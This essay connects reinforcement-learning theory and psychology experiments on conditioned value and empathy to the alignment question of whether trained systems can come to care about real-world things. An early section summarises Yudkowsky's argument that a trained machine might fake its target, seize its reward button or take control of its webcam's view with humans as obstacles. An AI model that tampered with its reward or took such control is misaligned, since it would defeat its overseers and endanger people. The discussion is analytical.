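# Human care for things beyond the senses, and what it shows about reinforcement learning

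## How reward from the senses could produce care for things out of sight

People care about many things that they cannot see, hear or touch. They mind how a friend feels, they keep promises to the dead, and some give money to benefit people who will live a century from now. A parent whose daughter is studying abroad and has not written for three days may lie awake wondering if she is ill. Nothing in the bedroom looks or sounds like the daughter, but the parent wants her to be well in a city two thousand kilometres away.

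Reinforcement learning theory describes how animals, people and computer programs learn from signals of success and failure. In a living brain those signals start from the senses, such as the taste of sugar, the touch of a warm hand or the sight of a smiling face, yet the parent somehow ends up wanting something about the distant city. Psychologists study how this happens, as do some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems pursue what their makers intend. These researchers can give a machine a signal when it does well, and they would like it to end up caring about something in the world, such as whether people are safe. They disagree about whether the human case shows a way to do this.

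In this literature, reward means the internal signal that drives learning. The things people usually call rewards, such as sugar, a smile or a banknote, only trigger that signal. The reward function is the rule that determines when the signal comes and how strong it is; a newborn's includes something like a large reward for sweet milk in the mouth. The world model is the learned picture of how things are and how they change, including things the learner is not currently perceiving. The parent's includes the daughter's flat, the time difference and the flu that goes round every November. Many entries in a world model are latent variables, which the learner infers and never senses directly, such as the daughter's health. Her hoarse voice on the telephone is a cue, a feature that the parent perceives and from which the parent may infer that she is ill.

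Credit assignment is the process by which a learner settles which thoughts, features or actions to strengthen after a reward. A toddler who finds honey after opening a blue cupboard, humming, might afterwards look for blue things, open more cupboards or hum. One of the most common formulas for such learning comes from Rescorla and Wagner's work on conditioning in 1972. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses it to describe how a neutral stimulus gains value:

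V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V is the value the learner attaches to a stimulus, R is the size of the reward on a given occasion, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and the reward is 10 each time, V rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and approaches 10. If the reward stops, R falls to 0 and V shrinks by a fifth on each occasion, a process psychologists call extinction.

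The formula also shows why the parent's case is difficult. Suppose that a learner keeps a separate V for each feature of a situation, and that the daughter's cheerful voice and her good health have always occurred together. Both features then receive the same updates and end with the same value, so the rule does not favour her health, which is hidden, over the voice the parent hears. If she had sometimes sounded well while she was ill, the rule would, if anything, have favoured her voice, because it would still have triggered the reward, at least until the parent found out. So if the parent would gladly give up the phone calls to keep her healthy, something besides this rule must explain that preference.

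### Why reward may stop at the senses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts this difficulty among his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone by default. In item 19 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of such reasons, he argues that nobody knows how to use reward, sensory input or a loss function (the error score that training reduces) to make something inside a system point at particular things in its environment. He thinks current training aims at most at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward".

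*Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes designers who want a machine to put a real apricot on a plate. They train it on a signal that reads 1 when the apricot is there and 0 when it is not. As long as the signal is always accurate, learning to get a 1 and learning to supply an apricot are the same task, so the signal can't distinguish them. The designers discover which one the machine learned only when it can easily make a fake that fools the human observer, seize the button that controls its reward, or alter the link between the button and what it senses.

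Yudkowsky adds that the failure would be lethal in a powerful system. A machine whose goal is a certain reading on its webcam does best by taking permanent control of whatever the webcam shows, and people are an obstacle to that. He says we know of no function of webcam input that gives a high value only in worlds where the people outside the picture are safe. He insists that this is a fact about the environment, which a cleverer learning algorithm would not change.

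His claim, which readers sometimes overstate, is that there is no known and reliable method for making a system's goals refer to the world. He allows that goals might come to do so by accident, and he concedes that "Humans ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though they also have many drives that concern only their own inner states. In item 16 he cites humans as a warning, because natural selection optimised them for reproductive fitness alone and they do not explicitly pursue it.

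### The reply from existing minds

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that the same human case gives reason for optimism about understanding alignment, though not necessarily about outcomes. The argument came from a habit Turner credits to Pope, of asking how humans get past an alignment problem whenever it looks hard. Alignment researchers had long discussed how to build a machine that wants real diamonds rather than a sensor reading that indicates diamonds, and had proposed highly abstract designs. Turner complained that they had skipped an obvious source of evidence, since some people already care about diamonds and many more care about dogs.

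The argument starts from the fact that some people care about real dogs. Their brains are physical systems that a genome and an environment produced together, so there must be a step-by-step causal explanation of how a particular brain came to care about a particular dog, even if nobody knows it yet. It is not certain that any process could produce an ideal machine that someone has only imagined. Researchers should therefore study how people's values form before investing in speculative designs.

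Turner and Pope qualify their argument. Turner says he does not want to argue that because things turned out well enough between people and dogs, they will probably turn out well between people and a machine slightly more capable than a person. He does not claim to know the mechanism, and he grants that it may depend on peculiarities of the brain. He also grants that human value formation may be too complicated to learn from for now, in which case he would return to it with each new insight into learning systems. Whether the mechanism would carry over to machines is also disputed.

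Put that way, the reply does not contradict item 19. Yudkowsky says that no method is known, and Turner and Pope say that an unknown one operates in every caring person. They disagree about which process in the human case to compare with AI training. Yudkowsky looks at evolution, which selected genomes for fitness and produced creatures with other aims. Turner looks at how reward circuitry shapes one brain over a lifetime. He thinks this is the closer parallel because both a brain and an AI learn by many small updates, through reinforcement and learning to predict. He also points out that this process has run billions of times, while evolution has produced general intelligence once. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, but unlike a neural network, a brain starts its lifetime with circuits that evolution shaped over a very long time.

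Turner also rejects the view, which item 19 seems to presuppose, that reward represents the goal and a successful learner ends up wanting it. He sees reward as a tool for changing how the learner thinks. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat when its front paws leave the ground. Lifted paws are not the trainer's final goal, and the treat only moves the dog's habits toward the trick. Turner concludes that if nobody knows how to make a trained system care about diamonds, nobody knows how to make it care about its webcam or its reward either. This removes the presumption that a learned goal will be about sense data by default. It doesn't show how to make a system care about diamonds, and Turner does not claim to have a reliable method for superintelligent agents.

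One reader objected to the premise about diamonds, arguing that nobody values them for their chemistry. On this view, people want a scarce symbol of wealth because marketing has taught them to, and the stone is only a means to it. The dog example is harder to explain away like this, but the objection shows that the argument depends on people wanting the distant thing for itself.

### Means, ends and the devaluation test

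A person values an end for itself and a means because it leads to something else. Rigoli notes that one thing can be both, as when someone runs for the pleasure of running and also for their health. The parent could in principle value the daughter's health only as a means, like the diamond on the objector's account, perhaps to avoid guilt or the neighbours' disapproval, or to stop the unpleasant feeling of worry. Explaining this care for something distant would then only require explaining why the parent seeks comfort.

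Introspection is little help here, but psychologists have found a way to study the question in rats, starting with conditioned reinforcement. An experimenter repeatedly shows a hungry rat a light and then gives it food, until the light alone makes the rat salivate. The experimenter then adds a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. Rats press it again and again. The once-neutral light has become a conditioned reinforcer, something that is rewarding because it was paired with reward.

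The rat may press the lever because it has come to want the light, or because it still wants only food and expects the light to bring it as before. The devaluation test distinguishes these explanations by removing the value of the original reward and observing how the animal then responds to the learned object. In the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005), which Rigoli treats as decisive, the food was sugar dissolved in water. After the pairing phase, the experimenters gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick. They then tested the rats with the lever and the light.

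The rats kept pressing even though sugar was now something to avoid. If the light were only a means to sugar, they should have stopped. The light's value no longer depended on the value of the sugar it had signaled, and Rigoli concludes that the rats valued the light as an end. Burke and colleagues obtained supporting results in 2008.

Two details strengthen this inference. First, the rats got the lever only after the devaluation, so they cannot have been repeating a habit of pressing it from when the sugar was good. Second, the lithium chloride made the rats sick, so they experienced the devaluation. An earlier study by Balleine (1992) shows why that matters. Experimenters trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, because they had only ever eaten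 this food while hungry and had not yet learned that it was worth little on a full stomach. Once they could taste it while full, they stopped pressing after a few trials. Pressing after a devaluation that the animal has not experienced is therefore not evidence about its ends.

How much a learned value depends on the original reward is a matter of degree. Rescorla (1980) taught animals that a light announced food, and then that a tone announced the light, with no food in this second phase. After the food was devalued, the animals stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone. Rigoli interprets this to mean that the animals valued the light partly as a means and partly as an end, but valued the tone, which was one step further from the food, only as an end. He adds that nobody has yet tested the tone with a lever. If the pattern holds, values at the end of a long chain of learning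 would depend less on the original reward than values close to it, which is roughly what the parent's case requires after twenty years. The amount of training may also matter. Ordinary lever pressing survives devaluation after long training but not after short training, and nobody has tested whether the same is true of conditioned reinforcers.

Even a conditioned reinforcer that survives devaluation gradually stops motivating the animal if it keeps appearing without any innate reward. In ordinary conditioning, though, a response that has disappeared in one cage can return in another, which suggests that extinction suppresses a learned value more than it deletes it. Rigoli regards it as an open question whether the same is true of conditioned reinforcers.

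Parkinson's work with rats shows that reward can turn something the animal perceives, such as a light or a tone, into an end. The alignment dispute concerns things that the learner only infers, and this is the largest gap in applying the result to the parent. Rigoli considers whether an abstract concept could become an end in the same way. He imagines someone who has learned, through social approval, to value attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. That person's brain might infer that these have "respecting tradition" in common, and the person might then pursue tradition in situations that no one ever rewarded. Rigoli calls this speculative and offers no experiment to support it.

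He uses "reward function" for the scale on which a decision-maker rates outcomes, and he studies how experience changes that scale. In the narrower sense defined above, the reward function is the rule that triggers the learning signal, and that rule could stay as it was at birth while the person keeps acquiring new ends.

### Three explanations of human care

Shard theory, which Turner and Pope proposed in 2022, explains this care through credit assignment. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This produces a shard, a learned influence on decisions that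 is active in certain contexts, here when the friend is nearby. As the person's world model grows, shards can come to respond to things in the model as well as to things in view. The parent spent years receiving hugs and laughter while thinking about the daughter. This strengthened thoughts about her, so the thought of her lying ill abroad now moves the parent.

This account is attractive because it requires the genome to specify so little. No gene can contain a circuit for a particular daughter, yet her parent cares about her, so learning must explain much of that care. But the account must also explain why reward reinforced the concept of the daughter's welfare when the sound of her laughter was just as active at the time. It also has trouble with sudden changes. One sympathetic critic describes a man who has given to his local community since childhood, reads utilitarian philosophy (on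 which everyone's welfare counts equally) and sends his money elsewhere. His new conviction prevails despite having almost no history of reward. The critic proposes adding a planner that reasons about how to satisfy the shards and can override any of them.

Steven Byrnes, who builds theories of the brain for use in AI safety, gives evolution a larger role. On his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring the genome largely fixes, generate reward, while the cortex learns a world model from scratch. The innate part cannot look up "daughter" in the learned part, because no two brains store the concept in the same place. Instead, predictors between the two parts train on the innate part's past signals and use the person's current thought to forecast things the innate part responds to, such as food or pain. The innate part then calculates reward from those forecasts. An evolved rule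 can therefore respond to the content of a thought, and a thought can produce reward even when its object is out of sight. On this account, a parent's care would rest on inborn social drives, and a learner without them would not acquire it however many smiles it saw. Rigoli reports that in every culture researchers have studied, very young children spontaneously help others and seek bonds with adults. That is good evidence for innate social motives, but weaker evidence that they work through thoughts in the way Byrnes describes.

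Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, accepts much of shard theory but disagrees about where values come from. He thinks they come from a very long process of social construction, shaped by innate drives and the demands of keeping large groups together. In his account, people mostly acquire these values through language, by learning which words and ideas go together, much as a text-predicting program does. Experience of reward then connects the abstractions to something felt. Rigoli describes a related process, imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts the goals that someone else pursues. He suggests that it evolved because it makes social learning more useful and cooperation easier. This kind of explanation is probably least promising for parental love, which depends little on language. It is more promising for concern about people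 who will live in three hundred years, because no one has ever met them or been rewarded by them.

These accounts overlap. Shard theorists accept that evolution built the reward circuitry, Byrnes accepts that most of the world model is learned, and Millidge accepts innate drives. They disagree about which of these parts explains why people care about things out of sight. A case of care can be evidence for or against each account once we know what triggered the reward, what the person came to care about, and what makes the care fail.

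Shard theory needs a history of rewards that could have produced the care, so a person who cares deeply about something that never accompanied any reward is a problem for it. The parent's history is easy to list, from the daughter's first smile to last week's call. It is harder to establish whether the care attached to her health or to her cheerful voice, because the two have gone together for most of her life. They separate when she is badly ill but puts on a brave voice, and a parent who then gets on a plane suggests that the care attached to her health. The way care fades or changes is also evidence. Care that fades after years without a call behaves like a lever press that is no longer rewarded. Care that disappears after damage to the inborn social circuits, while the person still learns normally from food and money, favours Byrnes's account. If care changes when someone moves among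 people who talk differently about who matters, that favours Millidge's.

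## A friend's happiness

A woman calls a friend to say that she got the job she wanted, and he is glad for her. Some of his gladness may come from her voice, which he associates with many good evenings. But he would also be glad if he read the news in a short email or heard it from her brother. These experiences look and sound nothing alike, but in each case he infers that she is happy, and her happiness seems to be what pleases him.

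Rigoli suggested that something this abstract might become an end in its own right, but had no experiment to show it. Zhang and Hackel (2025) come close to providing one in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*. They propose that people can attach reward to another person's mental state itself. Theories of associative learning usually hold that people link social cues such as smiles with rewards of their own, and so feel good when others thrive. That does not easily explain why people often show concern for someone's welfare whatever cues are present. Zhang and Hackel's proposal relies on Pavlovian conditioning, in which a learner finds out that one event predicts another without having to do anything, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In this case, the learner finds out that the other person's happiness predicts a reward.

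### Pairing a character's moods with money

They ran four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States, recruited through CloudResearch. Wachtel describes the tasks in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, an article for the researchers' university. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell, representing a gain or loss for the participant. For some participants the pairing was congruent, so they gained when the character was happy and lost when the character was upset. For others it was incongruent, with the gains and losses reversed.

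The incongruent group is important to the argument because people may come to like anyone who was present when they earned money. A comparison between paid and unpaid viewers could not separate this liking from concern for the character's welfare. In Zhang and Hackel's design, both groups saw the same character's moods followed by gains and losses. If the groups won and lost similar amounts, they differed only in which moods preceded gains and which preceded losses.

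Participants then saw new scenes with the same character and no money at stake. Those who had learned under the congruent pairing reported stronger empathic feelings. Learning only that the dog scene earned money would have given them no reason to feel anything in particular about a scene without a dog, so they must have carried over something more general. However, the feelings were self-reported, and people in experiments sometimes guess which answer the experimenters hope for. It is also unclear whether the congruent group became more sympathetic or the other group became less so.

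Participants with congruent training also worked harder to earn rewards while they looked at the character in a happy state. They earned these rewards for themselves, not for the character. *Learning Empathy Via Pavlovian Conditioning*, a conference poster by Zhang and Hackel (2023), had already reported a similar pattern of effort. The task resembles one used with animals, in which a cue that has come to predict good things makes an animal work harder for a reward, even though its work has no effect on the cue. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, a review of how people learn to help others, suggests that such cues could also make people more willing to approach and help someone. The effort result is therefore decent evidence that the character's happiness had become motivating, but weak evidence that participants wanted it for the character's sake.

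The final experiment comes closer to that. Participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones the character would like. Sometimes choosing a gift the character would like lost the participant points. Participants who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that gift anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing the other one.

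The gift task is a little like the devaluation test with rats, except that the points keep their value and participants have to choose between them and the character's pleasure. A participant who wanted the character to be happy only because happiness brought points would have no reason to give up points for it. Some participants did, which suggests that the character's happiness had started to matter to them for its own sake.

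Two things weaken the inference. Hesitation is a sign of conflict, but a participant who hesitates and then takes the points has not helped anybody. Participants may also resemble Balleine's rats, which kept pressing for food when full until they had tasted it in that state. A participant who has repeatedly seen the character's joy followed by a gain may lean towards the joyful option because they still expect a gain, even though that option now loses them points. If so, the preference should fade as these choices continue, whereas a preference for the character's happiness as an end should fade more slowly. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful", so it was presumably small.

 

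Some researchers had found that more empathic people learn faster which of their choices will benefit somebody else. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* tested this in three experiments, in which 1,188 people learned on behalf of real people in need. Raising or lowering participants' empathy made no difference to how well they learned. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they found only a weak link between greater empathic concern and better learning. So even if pairing moods with money makes people more empathic, it may not make them help more, and Zhang and Hackel's case for an influence on behaviour depends mostly on the gift choices.

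### Why the value settles on the mood

The scenes in these experiments have little in common. Dogs and bicycles come and go, and what recurs whenever a congruent participant's number rises is that the character is happy. A simple calculation shows why this matters. The formula in the previous section updates the value of each feature separately. Rescorla and Wagner's model also covers features that occur together. The learner adds up the values of everything present to get a total prediction, and each feature present then changes by the same amount:

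change in V = 0.1 × (reward − total prediction)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what the learner expected. The 0.1 is the learning rate.

An invented learner watches 20 different happy scenes and gets a reward of 1 after each. Every scene has the feature "is happy" and one feature of its own, such as a dog or a birthday cake. All values start at zero. In the first scene the total prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the values of "is happy" and the dog both rise to 0.1. In the second scene the prediction is 0.1 from "is happy" and 0 from the cake, so the error is 0.9. The value of "is happy" rises to 0.19 and the cake's rises to 0.09. The other 18 scenes update the values in the same way.

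| Scene | Total prediction | Prediction error | "Is happy" afterwards | The scene's own feature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

After n scenes, the value of "is happy" is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.88 when n is 20. The value of each scene's own feature never exceeds 0.1. If the character then gets a letter from an old friend, in a scene new to the learner, "is happy" contributes its 0.88 immediately.

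This result depends on the variety of the scenes. If the learner had watched the dog scene 20 times instead, the dog and the happiness would have shared every update and ended at about 0.49 each. A new happy scene would then be worth only 0.49, and the dog would be worth as much without the happy owner. Someone who sees a colleague cheerful only on Fridays at the pub may likewise turn out to like the pub. People learn to value happiness itself more reliably from a friend who has been happy at work, at weddings, on trains and over the phone, because nothing else was present every time.

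This partly answers the objection to shard theory that the learner's representation of the daughter's laughter was as active as its representation of her welfare whenever reward arrived. If someone's welfare shows itself in many ways, each sign is present only some of the time while the welfare is present throughout, so the rule favours the welfare. This requires no special mechanism for hidden things, only a learner who already represents them.

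People seem to learn about one another roughly as the rule predicts. *Associative Learning of Social Value in Dynamic Groups* (FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues, 2017) used games in which one player, the "dictator", decides how to split some money. Participants first learned that one dictator was generous. That dictator then made generous splits jointly with a new partner. Participants attached no value to the partner, because the dictator's presence already predicted the money. Psychologists call this blocking. In the rule, it happens because the total prediction already matches the reward, so there is no error to raise the newcomer's value. The later scenes' own features stay so low in the table for the same reason. Blocking did not appear when greedy robbers replaced the generous dictators, so the rule may describe learning about losses less well.

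If sad scenes with a loss of 1 alternate with the happy ones, the value of "is upset" falls towards −1 as the value of "is happy" rises towards 1. The character's face appears in both kinds of scene, so its value moves up and down but stays near zero. By this calculation, the learner ends up valuing the character's happiness but not particularly the character. Wachtel's article instead describes the finding as the brain treating someone "like a favorite". The two descriptions would predict different responses to a scene in which the character is neither happy nor upset, because a favourite should still please the viewer a little.

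For an incongruent learner the signs reverse. "Is happy" falls to about −0.88 after 20 scenes, and the learner comes to dislike seeing the character do well. Zhang's *Research projects*, a summary on a personal website, describes people coming to feel either congruent or incongruent emotions towards another person's general welfare. The same process that could produce care for a friend could also produce pleasure in a rival's misery. The researchers told Wachtel that this may explain why empathy often grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success tends to benefit everybody, and grows less easily where one person's gain is another's loss.

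The rule also predicts how long such care should last. Wachtel lists as a key finding that the connection stays strong after the rewards stop. The evidence is that participants still showed more empathy in scenes without money. Under the rule, a few unrewarded scenes should do little damage, but after ten, "is happy" would fall from 0.88 to about 0.31. Testing whether the bond resists extinction would take a long run of unrewarded scenes, preferably over weeks, which is much closer to the conditions of an ordinary friendship.

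### What the learner has to bring

The worked example included "is happy" as a feature from the start. The rule distributes value among features the learner already represents, but cannot add new ones. Zhang and Hackel's participants were adults who had been recognising happiness since childhood, and the cartoon made the character's feelings easy to recognise. A learner without the concept would have spread the value over the dog, the cake and whatever else was on the screen.

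The rule also cannot distinguish "is happy" from a smile that the illustrator draws the same way every time, just as it could not distinguish the daughter's health from her cheerful voice. The gift cards help, because participants had to consider what the character would enjoy and did not need to see a smile to do so. However, none of the tests separated real happiness from the appearance of it.

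Friends are harder to read than cartoons, and people have to learn how to read each one. Zaki, Kallman and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while they repeatedly met three individuals whose faces and words gave conflicting signs of emotion. For one individual the visual signs were the reliable ones, and observers had to learn such differences from feedback on their guesses. Learning what a friend feels is different from learning to care about it, but the two probably support each other. Someone who has learned that a particular friend smiles when she is nervous has a reason to represent her smile and her happiness separately in the world model, and credit assignment can treat them differently only if the model does so.

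Participants probably brought some sympathy with them as well. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* cites research in which two-day-old babies looked longer at happy faces than at fearful or neutral ones. It also cites experiments in which smiling strangers received more help and cooperation in a single meeting. Babies that young have had little time for conditioning, so the attraction of a happy face is probably at least partly innate, as Byrnes would expect. Looking longer at a face is still much less than caring how the person feels.

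Prior sympathy also changes what the experiments can show. Suppose the learner in the worked example starts with "is happy" at 0.4. Twenty congruent scenes raise it to 0.93, a gain of 0.53. Twenty incongruent scenes, each with a loss of 1, lower it to −0.83, a drop of 1.23. More than two thirds of the difference between the groups would then come from people losing sympathy they already had. In this calculation, four incongruent scenes are enough to turn mild goodwill into mild ill will. Real people surely change less easily than this, and the modest size of the measured effects suggests that a few minutes of pairing only slightly shifts a disposition already formed by years of experience or by the genome.

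### Generosity and the money received

People also learn from rewards about hidden properties of a person besides happiness, such as generosity. Hackel, Doll and Amodio studied how people learn that someone is generous in *Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards* (2015), ten years before the cartoon experiments. Hsu and Jenkins describe the task in a commentary excerpted by MindBlog (2015). Participants dealt repeatedly with eight partners, four supposedly human and four slot machines. On each trial they chose between two people or two machines. The chosen partner had received some points for that trial and shared a proportion of them.

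The arrangement separates how much a partner gives from how generous the partner is, which usually go together. Suppose Anna receives 100 points and shares 20, while Ben receives 30 and shares 15. Anna gives more points, but Ben gives half of what he has and Anna gives a fifth. A learner who tracked only the points would prefer Anna, while one who tracked generosity would expect Ben to give more if both had the same amount.

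Participants learned about both the rewards and the trait, and they relied more on the trait when they had to choose in a different context. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, showed that both kinds of learning involved the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Learning about traits also drew on a network that is active when people form impressions of others. People evidently can learn from what they infer about a person as well as from the reward itself. Still, knowing that Ben is generous is useful to anyone who wants points, so the 2015 task shows only that people learn about a latent variable. In the cartoon experiments, the latent variable itself seems to gain value.

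Later work suggests that the two kinds of learning affect later choices differently. In *Reward Learning Positively Biases Widespread Impressions and Social Choice*, participants played a sharing game and then made choices in many other games and imagined situations. They favoured generous partners mainly where generosity was relevant. They favoured partners who had paid them well slightly, and to a similar degree, in almost every situation, and rated them more positively on all sorts of traits. Hackel's research group, the Social Learning & Choice Lab, gives the example of a friend who buys lunch and seems both rewarding and generous. If the friend's company is generally rewarding, some of the goodwill towards her will be of this general kind, which need not involve concern for her welfare. The cartoon experiments include an incongruent condition that guards against mistaking such goodwill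 for concern about another's welfare, but ordinary life has no such condition.

Trait learning is also less robust than the original result might suggest. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* repeated the task with voices as well as faces. The earlier findings held with faces. With voices, participants' choices reflected only how much the partners had paid, although they rated generous partners more highly when asked. The researchers doubted that these participants had learned about traits through reinforcement, and suspected that they had formed their preferences in another way, possibly by remembering particular episodes. Participants also gave higher ratings to generous slot machines. A slot machine has no character, so part of what looks like learning about a person's mind may be learning about proportions.

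### Watching a friend win

In the cartoon experiments, the reward was money for the participant. The man whose friend got the job receives nothing but is still glad. If her success directly produces a reward signal in him, he doesn't need a payment to keep caring about her.

Researchers scanned 46 people while they won money for themselves and watched a friend and a stranger win. All three kinds of win activated the ventral striatum. People with a stronger response to a friend's gains also did more everyday acts of kindness. This fits the idea that another person's good fortune can be rewarding, but the correlation doesn't show whether the response leads to kindness, kindness leads to the response, or a warm temperament leads to both.

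Other studies suggest the finding is less general. Researchers pooled 25 imaging studies in which participants watched people ranging from strangers to relatives benefit, and found that the ventral striatum responded selectively to participants' own rewards. Some of the individual studies did find a response to other people's rewards, usually when the other person was a close friend or the participant's mother. In *I am happy for us*, the region was more active when participants played for their parents than when they played for strangers.

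A brief kindness does not seem to be enough to make the brain's ventral striatum respond to another person's winnings. In *Neural correlates of vicarious reward processing and peer victimization experiences*, children in late childhood won and lost money for themselves and for peers who had earlier included or excluded them. The ventral striatum responded more to wins than to losses when the children played for themselves, but not when they played for either kind of peer. Yet the children said they liked winning more for the peers who had included them. The researchers suggest that being included by a stranger does not create enough closeness, citing earlier work that linked the response to a friend's winnings with the quality of the friendship.

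If reward comes from a long shared history, closeness should matter, since strangers' moods have never predicted anything for the participant. In line with this, *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* cites a finding that repaying a stranger's trust raised activity in the ventral striatum only when people dealt with the same stranger several times. But closeness would matter just as much if people have inborn drives towards kin and companions. The scans can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because participants have both the longest history and, perhaps, the strongest inborn bond with their parents and close friends. Striatal activity alone also doesn't prove that someone is pleased, since the same region helps people interpret social situations.

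Shared history does not explain every response well. The Social Learning & Choice Lab reports that people who are highly invested in a group they belong to show a larger response when a fellow member wins money than when an outsider does. If the fellow member is a stranger, the win cannot be rewarding because of past good times with that person. Either people generalise from those they know, or they have absorbed a view of who deserves their concern.

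## People who are absent or dead

Suppose the woman who got the job has to move abroad for it. A year later her friend at home still hopes she is happy, although she seldom writes. He thinks of her on the bus, or when he passes her old flat, and nothing pleasant happens as a result.

According to the learning rule used so far, his concern should fade. If its value starts at 1, and each thought of her is a learning step with a reward of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, then each thought removes a tenth of the remaining value, leaving 0.9ⁿ after n thoughts. The value is below half after 7 thoughts and about 0.04 after 30. A man who thinks of his friend twice a day would be nearly indifferent to her in two weeks.

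An occasional letter would not help much. If every tenth thought comes with a message that gives a reward of 1, the value ends up moving between about 0.06 and 0.15, because the rule follows the average reward. A much lower learning rate only delays the decline. At 0.001, the same decline takes about 3,200 thoughts, or a little over four years, but someone who learned that slowly would need just as many good evenings to become fond of her.

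Some friendships fade like this, but many don't, and people go on loving parents who died decades ago. So at least one assumption in the calculation must be wrong for feelings that last. Perhaps thinking about someone doesn't trigger learning, or perhaps it brings some reward. Byrnes's account of social feeling uses both ideas.

### How a thought could bring reward

Byrnes's account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) begins with crude detectors in the innate part of the brain. One responds to things that skitter like spiders, so it also responds to harmless centipedes and misses a venomous spider that keeps still. Others respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have detectors for their own species, since they mate with, herd with and look after one another in ways they don't with other animals. In his account, these own-species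 detectors all switch on one innate signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species).

The detectors work only when someone is there. What Byrnes calls short-term predictors, which link a person's current thought to innate signals, remove this restriction. Over the years, the man's idea of his friend has been active whenever her face or voice set off the detectors. The idea alone now leads the predictor to forecast the signal, and the forecast can switch the signal on. The man can therefore be "thinking of a conspecific", in Byrnes's technical sense, on an empty bus.

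The predictors could still unlearn this if every thought of an absent person counted as a false alarm. In an example from Byrnes, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. A reflex pulls their attention to the spider, so the predictor links the alarm with spiders and not with the singer. Byrnes proposes that such a predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in view. During a daydream or a memory, the brain still uses the predictor but does not update it. If the predictor behind the conspecific signal works the same way, thinking about an absent person does not weaken it.

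The man also has to register how his friend feels. Byrnes thinks that another predictor learns, while a person attends to their own body, that the idea of feeling pleased goes with actual pleasure. He suggests that when the conspecific signal comes on, it interrupts this attention to the body for a fraction of a second, and the part of the world model that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the person being thought about. If the man pictures his friend laughing with new colleagues, the idea of pleasure becomes active and the predictor responds as it would to his own pleasure. Because the conspecific signal is on at the same time, the innate circuitry can register the pleasure as hers. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, although he says that even this may be too grand a name for a learned association between a person and a feeling.

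A further innate setting, which runs from friend to enemy, determines the response. If she counts as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces reward and her apparent distress produces negative reward. For an enemy, the signs reverse. The response is larger when more seems to be at stake, so people may react more strongly to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's. Experience helps determine the setting, since someone who is often around when good things happen, even just by providing food, moves towards the friend end. On this account, the pleasant evenings of years ago made her a friend, and the innate circuit now turns thoughts of her doing well into reward. Part of the difficulty remains, because something must also keep her at the friend end after the evenings have stopped.

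In *Social drives 1* (2025) Byrnes explains why evolution might have built a brain like this. A big spider nearby is dangerous whether or not a person can see it. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that a person only believes is behind the sofa. The hidden spider might at first seem frightening because it resembles a visible one. But if the resemblance affected only what the person had learned to expect, and not the reward signal, hidden spiders would bring no negative reward. The person would learn not to fear them, and could then deal with a spider by closing their eyes.

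Byrnes's solution is that the generalisation happens before the reward signal. The predictor responds to the belief that a spider is near, this response produces a real negative reward, and ordinary learning then keeps the fear in place. He applies the same reasoning to a friend far away. Suppose each thought of her doing well brings the man a reward of 0.5, half of what her company used to bring. The value then falls towards 0.5 instead of 0. After 30 thoughts it is about 0.52, and further thoughts hardly change it.

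Byrnes accepts that extinction happens. He writes that a learned desire will "promptly be unlearned" when it fails to predict reward, but he claims that in this case the reward continues.

He regards the innate detectors and the short-term predictors as solid, and feels fairly good about the role of attention and the brief simulation of feelings, though these are newer ideas. He calls the circuit that turns a friend's pleasure into reward much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons carry the conspecific signal. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them, but grants that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The explanation of the man's care for his friend abroad depends on the speculative circuit as well as the solid parts, so it is no more certain than that circuit.

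### Whether empathy comes for free

Millidge had offered a simpler explanation in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). No animal can experience every possible situation, so the brain needs a learned estimate of how rewarding each one would be. Storing wholly separate concepts for "I am eating chocolate" and "somebody else is eating chocolate" would be wasteful, so the two share much of their representation. An estimate trained on eating chocolate oneself will therefore assign some reward to somebody else eating it. Empathy would then begin as a generalisation error, which evolution could later strengthen, restrict or turn into spite.

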